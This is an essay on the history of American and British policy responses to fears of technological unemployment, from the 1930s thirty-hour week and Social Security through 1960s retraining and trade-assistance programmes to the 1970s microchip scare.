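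New inventions also took years to spread. One researcher studied 20 major innovations for the commission and found that the average time from discovery to commercial use was still 14 years after 1945, down from 37 early in the century. The commissioners concluded that almost anything likely to matter economically by 1975 was already visible in 1966.

Their arithmetic could not settle the dispute with the structuralists, because it showed how much output the country needed but not whether extra spending could produce it. Killingsworth could accept every number and still argue that a shortage of skilled workers would hold output back, a claim that could be tested only by increasing spending.

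### The tax cut and the war

Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4%. It was still about 5% at the end of that year, then fell to 4.1% at the end of 1965 and 3.3% in early 1969. Many economists thought this settled the argument.

Killingsworth replied that other factors had also lowered unemployment. He estimated that by 1969 the Vietnam War had reduced the rate by 0.9 points, by taking young men out of the civilian labour force and encouraging others to stay in college. In 1965 the government began counting people in certain job and training programmes as employed, though it had counted people in similar programmes in the 1930s as unemployed. That change and the growth of the programmes lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, and a second change of definition in 1967 lowered it by 0.2. Together these accounted for 1.6 points of the 2.1-point fall, and he concluded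 that without them unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9%.

His estimate is a good correction for the whole period to 1969, but it weakens the commission's case less, because the commission's evidence stopped at the end of 1965. By then the unemployment rate had fallen 1.3 points from its level at the tax cut. The 1967 redefinition had not happened, and the large build-up of troops in Vietnam was only a few months old. Even if the programmes and the 1965 redefinition had already had their full effect of 0.5 points, the rate without them would have been about 4.6%, still 0.8 points lower than at the tax cut. Faster growth in demand therefore explains most of the early fall, but Heller had promised that the tax cut alone would bring the rate down to 4%.

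War spending is harder to count as evidence for either side. About half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, which Killingsworth took as evidence that the tax cut had not created them. An expansionist could answer that government weapons purchases are also a source of demand, and that employers hired many blue-collar workers once someone wanted what they made. The draft, however, lowers unemployment by removing people from the civilian workforce and creates no civilian demand for their labour.

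To explain why the least educated did so badly in a slump, the commissioners pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers liked best at the front. Employers judged people partly on ability and partly on schooling, race, sex or age. They hired only from near the front when demand was weak, and from further back as it rose. Unemployment in 1965 followed this pattern, falling from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates.

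Killingsworth objected that the number of less-educated men with jobs fell between 1965 and 1969, during a war boom. Both findings can be true, because a group's unemployment rate can fall when its members find work, but also when they retire, are drafted or give up looking.

After the war, unemployment rose again, from an average of 2.8 million people in 1969 to an average of 5.7 million in the 1970s up to 1978. In July 1978 Heller's successor told reporters that the government had to attack specific structural problems. Killingsworth was pleased, though he admitted that the totals did not prove him right. The same totals also fit the calculations of the commission, which had expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9% a year and warned that output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment steady, a pace the country had seldom sustained for long.

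### Displacement behind the averages

Many people still lost work. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954. Much of that decline happened during the Korean War boom, when national unemployment was around 3%, and all of it happened before Congress held its first hearings on automation. In 1966 factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

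The largest losses were on farms, where the number of owners and workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The commission's rule also applies to a single industry. Farm productivity rose by 5.7% a year, but farm output rose by only 1.4% because people can eat only so much food.

Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, described the effect on Black Americans in his introduction to the report. Mechanical cotton pickers, combines and chemicals pushed many of them off the land, and they reached the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled and unskilled jobs they could have taken. The commissioners wrote that too many of those who left farming "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". They blamed poor rural schools and racial discrimination as well as machines.

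In 1964, 9.8% of nonwhite workers were unemployed. The commissioners calculated that if nonwhite workers still had the same share of each occupation in 1975, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would be about two and a half times the national one.

Monthly unemployment figures don't show how many people are out of work over the course of a year. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of those 14.1 million, or roughly five to seven million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The commissioners could not say how many had lost them to machines, and admitted that nobody had a good measure of the distress.

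### What happened to the telephone operators

The effects of machines are easier to isolate in an earlier case. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced human operators with dial equipment across more than half of the American telephone network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. Because cities switched at different times, they could compare young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not. They also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family-tree records because women are usually hard to trace when many changed their names on marriage.

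After a city switched to automatic dialing, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The lost jobs had made up about 2% of employment among young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Ten years later, women who had been operators in these cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those aged 26 or over when the census first recorded them were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. In a government survey from the time, 78 displaced operators responded a year after losing their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, but neither had hired the other 27.

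Younger women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were about as likely to have jobs as young women before it, mostly because more of them became secretaries and typists or worked in restaurants. Many of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The estimate is not very precise. Feigenbaum and Gross could only just rule out, at about the 10% significance level, that unemployment rose by as much as the number of jobs lost.

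Where the Depression had weakened demand, there were signs that new jobs did not fully replace the old ones. This is good evidence for the expansionists, because the same machine did more damage in a weak local economy. It also supports a modest version of the structuralist case, since a 30-year-old operator with ten years' experience gained little from a typing job that went to an 18-year-old.

### Occupational change since 1880

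Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how much the mix of American jobs changed in each decade back to 1880. They sorted census records into 20 occupational groups and added up the changes in each group's share of employment, counting falls as positive, to get a total they call "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, sales fell from 10.8% of jobs to 9.1% and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which added 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn.

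The mix of occupations changed most between 1940 and 1970 and least between 1990 and 2017. In the earlier period, farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and the share of transport workers fell from 15% to 8% as people moved from railways to cars, while office and professional work grew quickly. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), using a separate measure going back to 1850, also found that recent occupational change was at a historic low.

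The leaders who worried about automation between 1955 and 1966 were right that work was changing unusually fast, but mass unemployment did not follow. Deming and colleagues describe the wave of automation feared in 1964 as one that never came, yet their own figures place that year in the most disruptive period they measured. The panic of the 2010s, by contrast, came near the end of the calmest period on record, so the pace of occupational change is a poor guide to when people will be alarmed about it. Deming and colleagues found signs of faster change since then, including a 25% fall in retail sales' share of jobs between 2013 and 2023.

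Churn measures change in jobs, not harm to people. A farmer's daughter who becomes a nurse adds to it as much as a farmer who ends up sweeping floors. It also misses anyone who stops working, because it counts only people with jobs. The unemployment rate leaves out those who have stopped looking for work.

Furman (2019), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation...*, thinks the most serious damage may have been to labor force participation. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from a peak of 98% in the 1950s to 89% in 2016. The decline was concentrated among men with no more than a high school education, whose pay had also fallen relative to that of college graduates. He suspects that technology explains part of the decline and trade probably another part. Few other rich countries had such a steep decline, though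 they used much the same machines, which suggests that American institutions also contributed.

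## What did the 1960s panic build, and what became of it?

Companies and unions acted before the government did. In 1959 the meatpacker Armour, which was closing old plants and modernising others, set up a fund for the workers who would lose their jobs. A committee of company, union and neutral members looked for ways to help them. SNAC's *Records, 1959-1970*, a catalogue entry for the committee's papers, links the committee to the economist George Shultz, who later became labor secretary.

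The money came from a levy on Armour's meat shipments, capped at $500,000. Kremen's *MDTA*, a 1974 history of the federal retraining law, gives the rate as 14 cents per 100 tons. At that rate Armour would have had to ship about 357 million tons to reach the cap, so the rate must be a mistake.

When Armour shut its Oklahoma City plant, it and two unions offered retraining to 431 of the workers. Only 170 applied, and 60 of those passed the screening. Many people concluded that the unemployed did not want to learn. Weber disagreed in *How to Retrain the Unemployed*, though he had a stake in the matter because he ran a retraining programme for the Armour committee in Fort Worth. He blamed the terms of the offer, under which the committee paid the first $60 of a course and half of the rest, up to a total of $150. Anyone who chose a $400 course had to find $250. He also thought the screening was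 too strict. State officials had advised more than 100 people, some with 20 years at Armour, to look for labouring work, though the courses on offer included typing, upholstery and cake-decorating.

Cost cannot be the whole explanation. General Electric offered retraining on almost full pay, but nearly all of the roughly 1,700 employees who had faced the choice by August 1961 took a lump sum instead. Weber's other explanation, that people enrol when they can see a job at the end of the course, fits both cases better.

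### The dockworkers' bargain

Dockworkers on the West Coast had more to bargain with because their contracts and customs limited the size of hoisted loads, the number of men in a gang and the ways employers could move cargo. On 18 October 1960 their union, the ILWU, agreed to give up such rules so that employers could change working methods and use labour-saving devices. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) sets out the terms.

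In return, the employers guaranteed a 35-hour week and promised $27.5 million over five and a half years to a fund for fully registered dockworkers. Casual workers had no claim on the fund.

Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the men hardly needed the money at first. When the contract ended in 1966, the fund still held $13 million. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union voted to spend nearly all of it on a $1,200 bonus for each of the 10,000 full-time longshoremen on the coast. The next contract dropped the guaranteed week.

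The union therefore gave up its guarantee before the largest changes in cargo handling had spread through the ports. In July 1971 about 15,000 ILWU members went on strike, mainly over the mechanisation of freight. The strike, then the country's longest by longshore workers, closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days, and Congress passed emergency legislation requiring arbitration.

The bargain survived. In a letter about automation at a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents the employers, called the 1960 agreement a landmark and cited it in support of new machinery. Fortune (2023) reported a new six-year contract for 22,000 dockworkers at 29 ports. Employers kept the right to introduce new technology, and full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*.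 The association has an interest in showing how well it pays, and its average leaves out workers without full-time registered status. Even so, no other group covered here gained as much from a promise made during the panic.

### The retraining law

Kennedy set up the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy in February 1961, a month after taking office, without needing an act of Congress. Henry Ford II and Arthur Burns dissented from its 1962 report on automation. Jeung (2020), in *Labor Market Policy American Style*, describes the committee as an experiment in getting unions, employers and government to deliberate together about automation and strikes. It did not last long, because unions and employers went back to fighting over territory. Jeung thinks its failure helped turn Kennedy from public spending towards tax cuts.

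The Senate had passed a retraining bill five months before the committee's report, so the report could not have been the origin of federal retraining. Much of the idea was also older than the alarm about automation. Pennsylvania began training its unemployed in 1952, and taught 28,000 people in 1958 alone. In 1955 Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois introduced a bill to help depressed coal and textile areas, with some money for retraining. Eisenhower vetoed later versions in 1958 and 1960, and Kennedy signed one in May 1961 as the Area Redevelopment Act. Most of its money went to attracting industry to particular places, so workers displaced elsewhere got nothing from it.

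Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania wanted a national retraining programme. According to Kremen, William Cooper, who supervised trade education in Pennsylvania's programme, drafted Clark's bill in the Washington offices of the American Vocational Association, the lobby for vocational educators. Michael March, an analyst at the Bureau of the Budget, thought the vocational schools were archaic. He pressed the labor secretary, Arthur Goldberg, to send Congress a rival bill that gave the Labor Department control and had the federal government pay the full cost. The association replied with 34 amendments. Senators accepted 20, and the resulting bill looked much like Clark's.

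Union leaders gave retraining low priority because they thought the real problem was weak demand. They took an interest in the Manpower Development and Training bill mainly when it led to a contest over which department would run the program, and they sided with the Labor Department. The act passed the Senate 60 to 31 and the House 354 to 62, and Kennedy signed it on 15 March 1962.

Senators designed the training allowances for established breadwinners. Under their version, which the House largely adopted, only heads of families with work experience could receive one, and no more than 5% of the allowance money could go to people aged 16 to 21. Weber expected the government to spend at least $500 million on public retraining in the first three years and to train about 590,000 people, which comes to less than $900 each. He called that forecast optimistic. He also noted that retraining had worked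 best abroad when there was already full employment.

The early programmes chose the people who were easiest to help. About 87% of trainees under the Area Redevelopment Act had at least a ninth-grade education, and the first 4,500 trainees under the new law had almost the same level of schooling. Officials in Bridgeport, Connecticut, considered 2,143 candidates for a machine-shop course and admitted 143. By the last count Weber had, 57 had finished and 53 of those had jobs. Government observers called this a success, but more than 750 candidates had failed the tests or interviews, and they presumably had the worst prospects.

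Goldberg had set up an Office of Automation and Manpower in April 1961, before there was a law for it to administer. Its successor, the Office of Manpower, Automation and Training, ran the department's work under both the depressed-areas law and the retraining law. In February 1963 Willard Wirtz, who had replaced Goldberg, put this office inside a new Manpower Administration. According to the Department of Labor's *Eras of the New Frontier and the Great Society 1961-1969*, an Office of Manpower Policy, Evaluation, and Research replaced it in 1966. The Labor Department dropped "automation" from the office's name the same year the national commission told the president that technology was not the main cause of unemployment. The Manpower Administration is now the Employment and Training Administration.

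### How retraining changed clients

As unemployment fell below 4%, officials began to aim retraining at people who were not ready for competitive employment. *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (Mullin 2022) traces this change through federal laws. Senators had tried in 1961 to keep young people from using up the training money, but even before unemployment fell that low, Congress had amended the 1962 act to serve high school dropouts. Under the 1964 anti-poverty law, the Labor Department also ran a Neighborhood Youth Corps, which had given work experience to more than 1.5 million young people from poor families by the end of 1968.

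Congress has replaced the law four times:

- The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 handed much of the administration to cities and counties and put more emphasis on the poor. It also paid for public jobs, which grew into its largest part.
- The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 cut spending and removed many of the public jobs. In 1985, 92% of participants came from families in poverty.
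- The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 set up "one-stop" centres open to people at any income, and gave trainees vouchers to spend at approved schools.
- The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 changed comparatively little.

Spending on employment and training programmes peaked at more than 0.4% of GDP in the mid-to-late 1970s and has been about 0.1% in recent years. In 2017 the federal government committed $13.9 billion to 43 programmes in nine agencies, or $2,112 per unemployed worker. Weber's figures for the early 1960s work out at less than half that amount per trainee, but they are in 1960s dollars, and the 2017 total is divided among all unemployed workers and covers much besides training.

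It is hard to say whether this counts as survival. The federal government still pays for training, which it hardly did before 1961, and politicians of both parties still support it. But by 1968 the programme Congress had created for workers who lost their jobs to automation had other priorities.

### Trade assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in October 1962, as part of a law that let Kennedy negotiate lower tariffs. Union leaders made the program a condition of their support, and George Meany of the AFL-CIO called it "indispensable". Although it came out of trade politics, it offered workers displaced by imports the same remedies Congress had just adopted for automation, on better terms. They could get free training, moving costs and up to 75% of their old wage for a year, or for 78 weeks if they were in training.

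For seven years no one qualified for trade adjustment assistance. Workers had to persuade the Tariff Commission that the United States had made a tariff concession, that imports had risen mainly because of it, and that those imports had caused the layoffs. A shoemaker whose factory closed because foreign shoes had become cheaper for some other reason got nothing. The commission changed its reading of the rules in 1969, but only about 54,000 workers had become eligible by 1975. By 1973 Meany was calling the programme "burial insurance", according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a study from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

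In 1974 Congress loosened the test to require only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The change did not help people who lost their jobs to machines. The same study asks whether a worker who loses a long-held job to imports needs more help than a neighbour who loses one to automation. Imports, machines and changing tastes often hurt a plant at the same time, and it can be impossible to tell which one closed it.

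By January 2017 the programme had covered more than 5 million workers, according to *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers* (Guth and Lee, 2017). The Department of Labor says the programme actually helped more than 2.5 million.

When Congress last renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 2015, it included a two-stage sunset clause, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains. On 1 July 2021 the programme shrank, and service workers lost the right to apply. A year later it closed to new groups, though people already receiving benefits could keep them. The House passed two large bills that would have extended the programme to 2028, but neither extension became law.

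Workers kept applying. *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) reports that by 9 December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for an investigation that the law did not allow. In May 2025 the Department of Labor shut down its online petition system and told people to use fax or email. The programme was still in its phase-out that December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 4 March, would repeal the 2015 cut-off and reopen the programme.

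### The commission and its proposals

The national commission had two tasks because senators had introduced two kinds of bill. In July 1963, Jacob Javits introduced a resolution for a 25-member commission to study automation and unemployment. That November, Philip Hart, with Hubert Humphrey and Joseph Clark, introduced a bill for a 14-member commission to study how new technology could meet community needs. That bill hardly mentioned job losses. Congress settled on 14 members and both subjects, so the commission's report, now remembered for its views on automation, also recommends river basin authorities and a model building code.

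The commission had a year to look ten years ahead. It met two days a month from January 1965 and reported in February 1966. John Snyder of U.S. Industries was a member until he died in April 1965. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM served but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because his company sold them.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress made unusually ambitious proposals for a body that had played down the threat it was set up to study. Besides making the government employer of last resort, its members wanted two years of free public education beyond high school, a national computer system to match people with vacancies, a wholly federal employment service, and permanent relocation aid. In June 1965 they had unanimously written to congressional leaders to ask for higher and longer-lasting unemployment benefits, which averaged about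 35% of former earnings, against more than 50% in most of the European countries they had looked at.

The commissioners' most radical idea was a floor under family income. They objected that welfare took away a dollar of benefit for every dollar a family earned, which amounted to a 100% tax. They also thought it strange that a family of five paid the same tax, nothing, whether its income was $500 or $3,500. Under a negative income tax, the Treasury would make a payment to the poorer family. One version, costing about $2 billion a year, would pay 14% of a family's unused tax exemptions and deductions. A family with $3,500 in exemptions and deductions and $500 in earnings would have $3,000 unused and receive $420, which would still leave it very poor. Closing half the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line would have cost between $5 billion and $8 billion. The commissioners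 asked Congress only to give the idea "serious study".

According to an essay on Bunk, a history website, the proposals were "ultimately shelved", and Congress has never enacted a general minimum income. The 1973 training law did create public jobs, the closest Congress came to the employer of last resort that the commission had proposed. Local governments ran the program, and by the late 1970s critics suspected them of using the money for posts they would have filled anyway. Congress tightened the rules in 1978 and removed many of the jobs in 1982.

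The members disagreed about whether and how their work should continue. Most favoured a permanent national body of private citizens that would monitor social change, forecast trends and suggest policies, though they endorsed no particular design. Philip Sporn, an electricity executive, thought a single official agency of this kind would be "the denial of the essence of a free society". He preferred temporary commissions and open debate. The union presidents Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes thought the proposal too weak. They wanted national economic planning on the western European model, without compulsion, and Daniel Bell and the civil rights leader Whitney Young supported them.

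Neither side got what it wanted, but the Office of Technology Assessment later did part of the job for Congress. It advised committees from 1972 to 1995 on a wide range of technical subjects, including displacement in the 1980s. In 1983, after requests from the Joint Economic Committee and others, it published a memorandum on how to estimate the jobs that automation would change. It then published a study of displaced adults, followed by the report on trade assistance. The office answered committees' questions but did not take on the role Sporn had feared, setting national goals.

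### Where each institution ended up

| Institution | Origin and money | Whom it served | Later history | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armour Automation Committee | Company fund, 1959, up to $500,000 | Workers at closing plants | Records stop in 1970 | Ended |
| Labor-management committee | Presidential appointment, 1961 | The president, as adviser | Broke down in disputes between unions and employers | Ended |
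| National commission | Public Law 88-444, 1964 | The president and Congress, as adviser | Reported in February 1966 | Ended |
| Office of Manpower, Automation and Training | Set up by the labor secretary after the 1961 and 1962 laws | Jobless workers, through the training programmes | Joined the Manpower Administration in 1963; replaced in 1966 | Absorbed |
| Manpower Development and Training Act | Public Law 87-415, 1962; at least $500 million expected for all public retraining in three years | Displaced workers, then mainly the poor | Replaced in 1973, 1982, 1998 and 2014 | Repurposed |
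| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Public Law 87-794, 1962; $1.6 billion in 1980 | Workers displaced by imports | Closed to new groups in July 2022 | Lasted 60 years, now ending |
| West Coast longshore agreement | Contract, 1960; $27.5 million | Registered dockworkers | Employers still cite it, and later contracts kept the right to mechanise | Lasted |

Two of these labels are debatable. The longshore fund was gone by 1966, but the exchange of pay and security for the right to bring in machines lasted. Anyone counting only the original promises to workers would put it under "ended". Trade assistance lasted longer in its original form than any of the other public programmes, but it provided no help in the first seven of its 60 years.

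### When the factory jobs went

The retraining system faced its hardest test after 1973, when large numbers of experienced factory workers began to lose their jobs for good. It had more money than ever by then, but spent it on low-income people, and spent less on each of them than the programmes of the 1960s had. Local administrators favoured short courses and help with job searches. Newly laid-off car workers who had earned good wages were usually a poor fit for these programmes.

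Trade assistance was meant for this kind of worker. In the 1980 fiscal year, as car imports rose and car makers laid people off, the Labor Department declared 684,766 workers eligible, about half of all the workers it approved between 1975 and 1981. The average worker received the first payment 14 to 16 months after the layoff. By then, between 50% and 71% already had a job, depending on the survey. Workers and unions took about seven months to file a petition, often because nobody had told them the programme existed, and the Labor Department and the states then took many more months.

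Very few of them got any training. Training, relocation and distant job searches together received $43 million, about 1% of the $3.9 billion spent from 1975 to 1981. About 48,000 people, 4% of those eligible, entered a course. Congress had created a trust fund to pay for the programme, but the Office of Management and Budget refused to set it up, saying workers could train under the 1973 act. But the Labor Department had reserved very little of that act's money for them. In 1980 and 1981 more than 80% of the trade-displaced workers in training paid their own fees.

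More money would probably not have drawn more workers into training courses. Two thirds of the workers who received the payments eventually went back to their old employers, whose jobs paid better than anything a course was likely to lead to, so waiting made sense. Workers at Armour and General Electric had reasoned similarly twenty years earlier. Waiting failed only in the 1980s, when millions of adults found that their old jobs were not coming back.

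Employers and unions also ran their own retraining schemes for car workers in these years. The introduction to Johnson-Rogers (2026), in *Rethinking Employee Retraining*, calls them a strategy for labour peace and concessions as much as anything else. This judgement is harsh, but it also fits the dockworkers' agreement, which served the dockworkers well. They had agreed their terms while employers still needed their consent, whereas a union negotiating over a plant that was already closing had much less to offer.

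The commission's shelved proposals would probably have suited the 1980s better than any other 1960s response to automation. Longer unemployment benefits and a minimum income would have covered laid-off car workers whether they lost their jobs to robots, Japanese imports or a recession, without months spent working out the cause.

Congress created a programme for all displaced workers as part of a 1982 training law, twenty years after it first set out to retrain people who had lost their jobs to machines. The results have been poor. Mullin cites a 2016 survey of the evidence by the economists Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, which examined the version that followed in 1998. The survey found that it raised the earnings of adult men and women in general by enough to justify the cost under reasonable assumptions, but that it appeared to do displaced workers more harm than good.

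## Did the panics of the 1930s, the late 1970s and the 2010s go the same way?

In the 1930s, fear of machines helped to create Social Security, the American old-age pension system, which is far larger than anything that came out of the 1960s panic. The Senate also voted for a thirty-hour week, and the federal government limited how long some factory machines could run. Both measures were more drastic than anything Kennedy or Johnson considered. The two later panics produced less. In the late 1970s, British and French ministers responded to fear of microchips mainly by subsidising the technology, and in the 2010s most governments that responded commissioned a report.

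### The thirty-hour week

In the winter of 1932 to 1933, a movement of engineers and social critics called the Technocrats drew national attention. Ciafone's *The Industrial Scrap Heap* describes their charts of more than 300 industries, in which employment peaked in 1918 while output kept rising until 1929. The Technocrats concluded that industry now needed so few workers that too few people would earn the wages to buy its products. The Triple Revolution memorandum made a similar argument three decades later. The Technocrats wanted engineers to run the economy in place of markets and politicians, but they offered few specifics.

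The unions had a simpler remedy, a shorter working week. In December 1932 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill, drafted by the American Federation of Labor, to bar from interstate and foreign trade any goods made where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. Stamm (1933), writing in the Trotskyist press, explained that the bill was worded this way to get around the Constitution's limits on Congress's powers. The ban would last two years and exempt canning, printing and several other industries.

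Black hoped a 30-hour week would create six million jobs, according to *Thirty-Hour Week*, because four people working 30 hours do the same 120 hours of work as three people working 40. But if hourly wages stayed the same, the three people already at work would lose a quarter of their income, and if weekly wages stayed the same, the employer's cost per hour would rise by a third. Critics said that sharing work in this way only spread the misery.

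All the union witnesses who supported Black's bill blamed machines for unemployment, but accounts differ on how much the bill had to do with automation. Kidd's *Black Thirty-Hour Bill* says that most people saw a shorter week as a temporary way to get through the Depression. President Herbert Hoover had already promoted a voluntary version. Frances Perkins, who became labor secretary in March 1933, recalled in her oral history for Columbia University that she had seen the bill as one of many attempts to put the Technocrats' theories into practice. Both accounts can be right, since the slump made the bill urgent and the machines gave its supporters a reason to think that ordinary recovery would not be enough.

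The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933. Accounts of Franklin Roosevelt's position differ. According to The Day's *That time America almost had a 30-hour work week*, which draws on the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, he supported the idea for a while and offered to go easy on antitrust reform if business leaders shortened the week voluntarily. After the vote he called it a "one paragraph bill" and too rigid. Perkins wrote a substitute that set minimum wages as well as maximum hours, but business leaders disliked that too. The lobbying that followed led to the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt signed on 16 June.

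Black's bill stayed in House committees for five years. On 12 August 1935, according to Voteview, senators voted 61 to 23 against substituting it for another labour bill. Some of the 61 may have preferred the other bill, but Black's bill had gone from winning by 23 votes in the Senate to losing by 38 while millions were still out of work. Two days later Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act. Hunnicutt thinks the president used pensions to placate the unions and weaken the campaign for shorter hours, which is consistent with the timing.

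Congress eventually regulated hours with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which led to the 40-hour week with overtime pay that is still the law.

### Limits on machine hours

Under the recovery act, trade associations could write "codes of fair competition" for their industries, which became binding once the president approved them. The cotton textile code, in force from July 1933, barred mills from running spinning spindles and looms for more than two 40-hour shifts a week, so the machines had to stand idle more than half the time. The code also made possible a rule requiring mills to get a certificate before installing extra machinery. The National Recovery Administration's *Amendments to Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1933) extended the 80-hour limit that November to printing, dyeing, thread-making and related work.

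Saving jobs is not among the reasons given in the code for restricting machines, and the mill owners' own associations had applied for the code. They probably wanted less cloth on the market and higher prices. Their exemptions also suggest that saving jobs wasn't the aim, since a mill could replace old looms with a similar number of new ones without a certificate, even if the new looms were faster and needed fewer weavers.

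The codes lasted less than two years. The Supreme Court struck them down in May 1935, about three weeks before the act was due to expire.

People with less power asked for stronger limits on technology. According to the American Historical Association, worry about technological unemployment led to calls for a "science holiday". In 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming introduced a bill to tax the use of labour-saving machines. Neither idea became law.

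### Counting the displaced

The Works Progress Administration, which gave public jobs to the unemployed, also paid for research into why people were out of work. In 1935 it began a National Research Project on "Reemployment Opportunities and Recent Changes in Industrial Techniques". The Works Progress Administration (1937) listed the project's subjects as employment, unemployment and relief. The project's staff worked with the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Mines and the Wharton School in Philadelphia.

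In 1898, after members of Congress worried that machines were displacing workers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a comparison of hand and machine labour in 60 manufacturing industries. In the 1920s it hired Ewan Clague, later one of the pessimists of the Depression, to measure output per hour in steel, cars, shoes and paper. According to the bureau's *Productivity Measures*, unions then pressed Congress for permanent funding, and in 1940 the bureau opened a Productivity and Technological Development Division.

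The Works Progress Administration closed in June 1943, when war production had created plenty of jobs, but the statistics continued. Budget cuts after 1952 stopped the bureau from collecting figures directly from employers, so it relied on other agencies' data. Its coverage still grew from 180 industries to more than 500 by 1998. The law, as OpenJurist reproduces it, directs the bureau to study "productivity and labor costs" and does not mention displacement. Unions had wanted the count to prove that machines were taking jobs, but it was repurposed as a standard measure of economic growth. It also gave both sides better evidence. The 1966 commission's case against the alarmists depended on figures for output per hour.

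### Old-age pensions

Union delegates had complained since at least the early 1920s that industry was throwing older workers on the "scrap heap". The Fraternal Order of Eagles, a mutual-aid society that campaigned for pensions, called these workers victims of "swift-speeding modern machinery". Many employers also thought older men were too slow for the new machines, and some set up company pensions to ease them out.

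Francis Townsend, a retired Californian doctor, had the most popular plan. He proposed paying $200 a month to Americans over 60, who would have to stop working and spend all of it within the month. He expected younger people to take their jobs and the pensioners' spending to revive trade. As Ciafone explains, Townsend's movement assumed that, with modern machines, only people aged 20 to 60 needed to work.

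Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security, which designed the Social Security Act, made the case more carefully. Its staff report *Old Age Security* (1935) said that mechanisation favoured youth, strength and the ability to stand nervous strain. But it called phrases such as "old at forty" exaggerated, and it found no proof that firms generally dismissed older workers. Those who did lose their jobs had trouble finding new ones, because many firms had age limits for hiring. Among people on relief who were looking for work in May 1934, 31% of those aged 65 and over had gone at least four years without an ordinary job, compared with 8% of those under 25.

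Those figures show that older people had a harder time finding work, but not that machines were the cause. Historians still argue over how badly industrialisation hurt the old, and in the 1930 census 70% of men aged 65 to 69 said they were working. Americans could also have wanted pensions without fearing machines. Germany had introduced old-age insurance in 1889, and the committee's staff counted twenty foreign countries that had followed the same principle. The staff also pointed to bank failures that had wiped out families' savings, and expected the share of Americans aged 65 and over to rise from 5.4% in 1930 to 11.3% in 1980.

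The fear probably brought in supporters with little else in common, since unions wanted relief for worn-out members, younger workers wanted vacancies and employers wanted faster workers. The Committee on Economic Security's *The Economic Problems of Old Age* also uses the argument about vacancies. One of its three reasons for retirement is that an old man who stays at work keeps a younger one from filling his place.

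Ciafone thinks the focus on machines also narrowed the coverage of the 1935 Social Security Act. The speeches usually portrayed the worn-out worker as a white man in a factory, and the act covered industry and commerce but excluded farm and domestic workers, including many Black Americans and women. Historians disagree about why Congress excluded these workers, whom it began to cover in 1950. Today roughly 70 million people receive Social Security, and eligibility doesn't depend on having lost a job to a machine.

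Americans largely dropped the issue of technological unemployment after 1940, when the war made productivity a priority, according to an Econlib summary of Amy Sue Bix's history of the subject. No commission had settled whether the Technocrats were right.

### Microchips in Britain, France and Australia

On 31 March 1978 the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a documentary about the microprocessor, which put a computer's central functions on one silicon chip. The film-makers warned that microprocessors could take over much skilled work and that Britain was unprepared. About 1.4 million people in Britain were unemployed at the time, and four years later the number had roughly doubled.

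James Callaghan's Labour government mostly responded by trying to get more chips into British factories. In 1978 it set aside £55 million for a Microprocessor Application Project, which helped firms learn about the devices and build them into products. The state's investment body promised up to £50 million to Inmos, a new British chip maker. Margaret Thatcher, who opposed most industrial subsidies, won the election of May 1979 but kept much of this support. Her government paid for a Microelectronics Education Programme in schools from 1980 to 1986 and set up more than 150 technology centres to train unemployed teenagers.

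Few of these bodies lasted. The government sold its stake in Inmos in 1984 and let the schools programme end two years later. The BBC's project to teach the public about computers had a more lasting effect. It commissioned a home computer from the Cambridge firm Acorn, whose engineers later designed the first ARM processor, the ancestor of the chips that now run nearly every smartphone.

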